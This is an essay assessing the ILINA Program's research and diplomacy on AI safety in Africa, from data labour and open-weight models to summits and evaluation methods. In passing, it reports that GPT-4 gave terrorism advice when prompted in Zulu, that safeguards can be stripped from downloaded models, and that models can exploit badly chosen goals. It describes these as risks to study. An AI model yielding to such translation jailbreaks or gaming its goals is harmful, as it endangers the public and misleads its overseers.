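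Other employers are harder to tax. Chinese AI companies recruit Kenyans over WhatsApp without contracts and pay as little as 5.42 USD for a shift of up to 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. African labellers have a stronger position when the work requires knowledge of local languages and culture. The head of the Data Labelers Association says such work is increasingly common, CryptoRank reports. A company that wants a good Swahili model can't hire for this work in every country, but it could still build a frontier model without it.

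### Altering open models

Developers in any country can fine-tune an open-weight model. The authors worry that someone could make a safe model dangerous this way, perhaps by accident. They focus on imitation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. One example is Vicuna, a chatbot built by training a Meta model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45 per cent of questions.

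More careful tests showed that such models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and still lacked its knowledge. But another model, Orca, improved by learning from explanations as well as answers, and new methods had made fine-tuning possible on modest hardware. The paper therefore proposes that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. The most capable fine-tuned models would need built-in monitoring, and their developers would need permission to release them if the risk was severe or highly uncertain.

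This claim has held up better than the two about compute and labour. In 2023, nobody could be sure that companies would keep releasing powerful open-weight models, but they have, and these models are close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Using a different measure, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

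A lag of a few months gives governments little time to prepare, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, as Semafor points out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the browser's users received the update. A skilled person could misuse such a model as easily in Lagos as in London.

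Nigeria's laws therefore matter more than they would if only a few companies held the weights, but they give Nigeria little power over anyone else. If Nigeria stops a developer from fine-tuning a dangerous model, someone abroad can download the same weights and do it there. Companies also don't need Nigeria's permission to publish their weights. Other governments may want Nigeria's help in preventing misuse, and might offer something in return, but they need the same help from every country with capable programmers.

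Enforcement would also require a competent agency. The paper acknowledges that most Global South countries have lacked well-resourced, efficient regulators, but argues that India and Singapore can run them when the goal is important enough, as they do for tax collection.

### Medicines and carbon

Finally, the ILINA Program argues that developing countries have often changed international rules through diplomacy, especially when they united around a persuasive story about what the rules were for. Its best example is a dispute over patents on medicines.

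The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, negotiated in trade talks that ended in 1994, required members to protect patents for at least 20 years. HIV/AIDS was then devastating countries such as South Africa and Brazil. South Africa led other developing countries in arguing that public health should come before patents. In 2001 the African Group at the WTO proposed a special meeting on access to medicines, and in June it made a written submission with 17 other countries, including Brazil and India. They wanted members to confirm that governments could use the agreement's public health safeguards.

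That November, at a meeting in Doha, WTO members declared that they should interpret TRIPS to support public health. They confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a drug without the patent owner's consent, and could choose its own grounds for doing so. This helped countries that could make generic drugs, but those that couldn't had to wait until August 30, 2003, when the WTO allowed them to import generics made under such licences. Importing countries had to give notice of the drugs and quantities they needed and take steps to prevent re-export.

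The second example is the 2015 Paris climate conference. India was the world's third-largest emitter of carbon and relied on coal to bring electricity to poor people. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that developing countries needed room to grow, and that rich countries should make the deepest cuts because they had caused most of the problem and had the most room to act. The final agreement says that developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute targets for their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

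Abungu and colleagues have "no doubt" that India's pressure made a big difference. It probably helped, but India was defending a principle already in the UN's climate convention, so it didn't have to persuade other governments to accept a new one. The African Group achieved more, because it changed how governments could use an agreement that already bound them.

The countries in both campaigns had bargaining power as well as a persuasive story. At the WTO, decisions normally need consensus, so rich countries couldn't settle the matter without the African Group. Some developing countries could also make the drugs themselves once they had legal protection. In Paris, an agreement without India would have left out one of the largest emitters.

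The African Group and India were also asking for looser rules for themselves, with more freedom from patents for the first and lighter obligations on carbon emissions for the second. ILINA wants poorer countries to help impose stricter rules on companies in richer ones. That is harder, because a country can often use an exemption on its own, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California without American consent.

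### Summits and superpowers

AI summits offer much less leverage than the WTO. Their declarations are mostly non-binding, so a government's refusal to sign has little effect on itself or the others. If every African government had stayed away from Delhi, American and Chinese companies could still have trained the same models. The African Group's success suggests that Africans should care less about the wording of a declaration than about whether a future AI body can make binding decisions and who gets a vote.

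Consensus decision-making in an AI treaty may be worth fighting for early. The ILINA Program describes how the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, won it at the UN's trade and development conference. A similar rule in an AI treaty would give African countries far more influence than their computing capacity does. It could also weaken the treaty or slow it down, since any country could hold up a decision to get something else it wanted.

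The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, could bypass such a body. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

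The best reason to doubt that the Global South will be decisive is that the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development by agreeing to limit the most dangerous training runs, without involving African countries. But talks have not yet produced limits, and a deal would not stop people elsewhere from altering models that are already public. It might also push developers to train in third countries, whose cooperation would then become valuable. African countries are more likely to help such a deal work than to bring it about.

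### The gap between India and Kenya

The 2023 paper's strongest evidence for African influence comes from Asia. Singapore had risen to third place in a global AI index, and India ranked second in the world for talent. The same index ranked South Africa 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd, which was last. Most African countries weren't ranked at all. The paper mentions the African results in a footnote and says these countries could catch up with serious investment.

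ILINA's later definition of the Global South excludes Singapore, the paper's best example of a small country that could have influence through skill and good administration. India remains, but it has more than a billion people and a very large technology industry, so its influence doesn't show what Kenya could do.

South Africa has the continent's best data centres, and Kenya has experienced data labellers, but neither controls anything a frontier developer couldn't replace. Diplomacy is more promising. The patent campaign worked because African governments acted as a group, had a clear demand, and found allies with more industrial capacity, such as India and Brazil.

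A country can also gain influence by giving up a technology. The ILINA Program says South Africa became an important voice on disarmament because it built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. No African country has a frontier model to give up, so none can gain influence over AI in this way.

### When influence weakens the rules

The ILINA Program also warns that governments may use their influence to weaken the rules if they come to believe that their countries need highly capable AI for development. They could oppose strict international standards, stop enforcing data protection law to attract AI companies, or keep labour protections low so that data labelling stays cheap. Misaligned AI would then become easier to build and release.

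Signs of this belief appeared well before the 2023 paper, which cites a 2018 report by the University of Pretoria and the consultancy Access Partnership. The report repeated a projection that AI could double growth rates in countries such as the United States and China by 2035, and argued that even a fraction of that increase would transform African economies. The Delhi declaration's emphasis on access and growth suggests that many governments now find this view attractive.

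They have good reasons. A health ministry with too few doctors may gain a lot from AI, and it would be unfair to expect poor countries to give that up because of a risk created elsewhere. But the ministry doesn't need every future model. A government could support wide access to existing systems and still want strict limits on training much more dangerous ones. The warning is most useful if it helps officials see that difference.

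To prevent a race to weaken the rules, ILINA recommends including Global South countries in negotiations from the start and holding training conferences where officials can learn about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. This could help, but officials may still decide that growth matters more. The patent and climate campaigns succeeded because governments were pursuing what they already saw as their own interests. ILINA would have to show governments that stricter rules for frontier AI also serve those interests, and that adopting them wouldn't mean giving up cheaper medicine, better schools or new jobs.

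## How does ILINA try to reach governments and summits, and has it worked?

ILINA has tried to reach governments by publishing through an American think tank, joining other African researchers in a shared plan, and hosting events where officials speak. The results can be sorted into four grades. An output is a paper or an event. Access means an official or an AI company listens. Adoption means one of them puts a recommendation into a policy, budget or test, and effect means risk falls as a result. ILINA has plenty of outputs and some good access, but clear cases of adoption are much harder to find.

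### Proposals through Brookings

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, featured ILINA's researchers several times in 2025. In February, Grace Chege, then a junior research scholar at ILINA, joined the panel for Brookings' webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Two days later, Brookings published an essay on whether open-access AI could help African countries take part in safety research. Chege probably wrote it, since it cites Chege's earlier work for ILINA and uses an interview with ILINA's Sienka Dounia.

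The essay's definition of open-access AI includes online access to a company's model as well as open-weight models. In principle, such access lets Africans study the safety of models they could never afford to build. But companies decide who gets access, and Dounia had met with scepticism when asking for it. Governments can restrict access too. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The US government abandoned the rule that May.

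Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African online platform, only 1 per cent had their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Another 4 per cent paid to use them over the internet. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits.

The essay advises researchers to present AI safety as a way to protect development projects that donors already fund. For example, they could show an education company how false information would damage its AI tutor. Researchers could also specialise in tests that AI companies run poorly, such as those in African languages, to give companies a reason to let them in. This approach is realistic about what donors want, but it leaves the companies in control.

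In May, Joanna Wiaterek, Abungu and Chinasa Okolo made a more direct proposal to governments, also published by Brookings. They addressed it to the Africa AI Council, a new body created by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries. They wanted the Council to convene a working group of African experts immediately, agree on a regional position and send the group to international meetings. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models used in Africa were safe and to study how the risks might appear in particular countries. The three thought a regional body could act sooner than national governments, whose plans often take one to two years or more.

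They suggested that the task force build on existing organisations, including ILINA. The byline describes Abungu only as a Cambridge doctoral student, so readers might not realise that he also coordinates ILINA.

The Council was an awkward choice for this job because its main purpose is to develop Africa's AI industry, and the proposal predicted that the Council would avoid positions that relied heavily on regulation. Three months later, Segun and colleagues still described the task force as something people had called for. There is no clear sign that the Council adopted the proposal.

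### A plan for the continent

Abungu co-wrote that later paper, the African agenda for AI safety, with 24 others. The lead authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance, so ILINA can't take credit for the whole plan. ILINA's most visible contribution is an essay by Chege, which Segun and colleagues cite when they criticise the African Union's AI strategy for containing little on technical safety measures.

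They found a great deal left to do. Of 41 African countries in a global index, only Kenya had evidence of government policy, government action and work by outside groups on AI safety. The index's data end in November 2023, so they miss more recent activity. The plan has five parts, and progress on them is uneven:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of people most vulnerable to economic and social harm. Thirty-six African countries already had data protection laws to build on, but only a few have turned their AI strategies into legislation or other concrete measures, according to Yilma and Wodajo.
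2. Create an African AI safety institute. The university hub in Cape Town does part of this job.
3. Teach the public about AI. The Global Center runs university short courses and was about to launch a free online one in February 2026, its legal director, Mark Gaffley, said in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).
4. Build a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns early, with tests in at least 25 African languages. In the same discussion, Okolo said it was still very hard to find basic information about AI harms in Africa.
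5. Hold an African Union forum on AI safety every year for at least a decade. The Union's 2024 strategy had already called for an annual conference. A consultation run by UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, has produced a declaration on AI governance, which is a related step but not a permanent safety forum.

The hub is the most concrete result, though the plan's lead authors helped to set it up. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) doesn't list ILINA among the founders, but several ILINA researchers are now also affiliated with the hub. The University of Cape Town plans a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers and workshops on finding weaknesses in AI systems. The course could bring ILINA's researchers into regular contact with officials.

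### Testing AI for African conditions

ILINA has a stronger claim to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), since five of its nine authors, including Gathoni Ireri, have ILINA affiliations. Ireri and colleagues argue that companies mostly test frontier models for places with reliable power, good data and enough skilled staff, then release them in places that lack these. In January 2026, for instance, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced 50 million USD to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, although only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.

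Their method starts by defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or losses of at least 5 per cent of a country's GDP. AI companies tend to use a fixed sum instead, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of 200 billion USD would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output but 150 per cent of Kenya's. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the 5 per cent threshold is about 40 million USD.

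Evaluators then work out how a disaster could happen by identifying a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the hazard do damage), and the exposure of people or systems to the hazard. Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with the global campaign to eradicate malaria that began in 1955. The disease was the same everywhere, but the campaign failed in Africa partly because it made too little allowance for weak health systems.

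To stay on the list, a harm must also be sudden, and it must be one that would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. The second condition directs scarce money to cases where AI matters most, but it is hard to apply in advance. If a militia could incite a massacre by radio, an evaluator would struggle to prove that the harm would not have reached the threshold without a chatbot.

Ireri and colleagues recommend that teams with little money start with past disasters and imagined scenarios, which mainly require desk research, and investigate further only when a risk looks severe. AI specialists elsewhere can estimate what a model could do, while local doctors or conflict analysts estimate what would follow. Britain's AI Security Institute offers free testing software called Inspect. Teams can use small models for routine tests and expensive ones for hard cases, and can compress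 open-weight models to run on cheaper machines.

The paper seems to overstate one cost. It says a project using 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) could cost 6,000 USD a month at 10 USD per million tokens, but at that price 50 million tokens cost 500 USD. A team would have to repeat the project 12 times a month to spend 6,000 USD. Buying hardware for the largest open-weight models costs 40,000 to 300,000 USD or more, so paying for online access may be more realistic for a small African team than the paper suggests.

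Ireri and colleagues also conclude that Africa probably couldn't produce its own kinds of misalignment. Developers everywhere train models with similar mathematics and designs, so a model can learn to exploit a badly chosen goal in any country. African languages and living conditions differ from those in most training data, but the researchers expect unfamiliar conditions to expose flaws a model already has rather than create new types.

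The Brookings paper from May notes that GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu, but researchers at Brown University in the United States had demonstrated that weakness in 2023 using Google Translate, which weakens any claim that only Africans can do this research. African researchers have a better claim to know which failures would matter most. A Kenyan nurse can say what staff do when the power fails and the chatbot's advice is wrong, and a local conflict analyst may recognise a coded insult that a translation program misses. An American company could hire these people, but it would first have to realise that it needed them.

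The paper proposes a method but reports no results from using it on a model. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on a draft, which shows access to a leading developer. If a company added a GDP-based threshold to its published safety policy, that would be evidence of adoption.

### The Delhi roundtable

ILINA's best-documented access to a government came at the Delhi summit. On February 20, 2026, it held a roundtable on safe and trusted AI in Africa with Tech Governance Project and AI Safety South Africa. The event page, AI Safety South Africa's *Toward Collective Action*, lists 31 attendees. Michelle Malonza, a co-author of ILINA's 2023 paper on countries without frontier AI, moderated part of the roundtable.

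The speakers were Okolo, Gaffley, the Cape Town mathematician Jonathan Shock, and Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology. Thigo had represented Kenya at the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes, so ILINA had the attention of one of the African officials most involved in its subject.

Thigo's most practical advice was about buying AI. Companies want government contracts, so a government can demand safety tests and the right to audit the system before it signs one. It should also avoid relying on a single supplier. Shock warned that a ministry which hands its decisions to an AI product may lose the skills it needs to make them itself again. Okolo, who had worked on the subject with the World Bank, said that suppliers were bombarding African governments with AI products, many of them unnecessary.

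Digital Watch reports broad agreement that African countries should cooperate, but no joint statement or government commitment. Shock announced that the University of Cape Town would share computing power with researchers across Africa, but that was the university's project. The roundtable gave ILINA access, but with limited reach. It was a panel, which Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* distinguishes from a place where negotiators draft the official outcome.

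### Which dangers should come first?

The hosts had advertised a discussion that would include catastrophic risks, such as biological and cyber threats, but Thigo called on Africans to "redefine what existential risk for Africa on AI means". "The chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on," Thigo said. Thigo thought a few scientists should study models that escape control, but that threats to democracy and social harmony were more likely and received less attention. Thigo also objected to systems that take African data while the profits go elsewhere.

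Shock took a milder position, saying that loss of control was extremely important to study but that disinformation was already damaging trust during African elections. Okolo argued that many governments would do more good by building hospitals, paying teachers and fixing electricity grids than by buying AI. Tombe and Kilungu emphasise dependence on foreign technology, harmful data extraction and exploitative work.

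ILINA argues that general concern about AI isn't enough. In May 2025, Abungu and the other Brookings authors wrote that African leaders had paid more attention to bias than to other risks, and that advanced AI could also bring worse wars, mass manipulation or even extinction. A government might pass a good law on biased lending and still have nobody who understands what a frontier model could do. Ireri and colleagues add that slow harms and sudden disasters require different methods.

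Thigo's joke about the nuclear button isn't a good reason to dismiss catastrophic risks, because a pandemic or an AI system that escaped control abroad could still reach Kenya. But Kenya has far more power over disinformation at home than over the training of frontier AI models abroad, so a Kenyan official can reasonably put disinformation first even if extinction would be far worse.

The claim that concern about catastrophic risk diverts governments' attention is hard to prove, because most of the African countries in the index had no documented work on AI safety, and Thigo said public officials weren't thinking about it. The claim is more plausible for researchers and donors, because there are so few of them. Neither side can claim clear public backing, at least in South Africa, where nearly 75 per cent of people in a national survey knew very little about AI, according to Gaffley.

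Some work serves both sides. Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Testing whether a model will write ethnic incitement in Amharic or Tigrinya addresses both a present harm and a possible cause of mass killing. A database of AI incidents would also help with both, and Okolo recalled discussing one with an ILINA researcher at the Paris summit.

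But low pay for data labellers, foreign ownership of data and pollution from discarded electronics mostly cause harm gradually, so they don't meet Ireri and colleagues' requirement of sudden harm. ILINA can fairly leave these problems to other organisations, but then it can't present its list of severe risks as a full account of African concerns about AI.

### Few staff, little money and many governments

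Even a government that agreed with ILINA might not be able to act, and access to an envoy is less useful if no agency at home has the staff to follow up. Thigo said African countries had AI strategies but not the policies or enough skilled people to carry them out. Many of his government colleagues thought AI meant ChatGPT. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, notes that governments also lack the money to attend global policy meetings consistently.

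The best argument for the regional task force that Abungu, Wiaterek and Okolo proposed is that it would let countries share a few experts, but it would still need funding. Okolo warned in Delhi against depending on foreign organisations, lenders and philanthropists whose projects may not match African needs. Both the Cape Town hub and ILINA depend on foreign support, the hub from governments and ILINA from donors.

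African governments also disagree and compete. Thigo began by saying that the continent wasn't homogeneous and that the answer would be Kenyan. Asked later how to improve cooperation, Thigo replied, "Stop competing", and complained that countries were wasting money on rivalries, such as over who could build the best data centres.

Several bodies now claim some role in coordinating African governments. The African Union has 55 members, its own AI strategy and an advisory group on AI, peace and security. Smart Africa has fewer members and a separate AI Council. The Delhi summit added the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. UNECA's declaration suggests that African governments can agree on a text, but a shared budget or a task force with real powers would be harder to agree on.

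Shared terms for buying AI would require less agreement. If ten governments demanded the same safety tests and audit rights, a supplier would find it harder to play them off against each other, and a ministry without AI specialists could copy the clauses. Thigo suggested that the roundtable's hosts consider writing guides for these negotiations. ILINA already trains law graduates who could help draft a guide, and a government contract that used the guide's clauses would be clear evidence of adoption.
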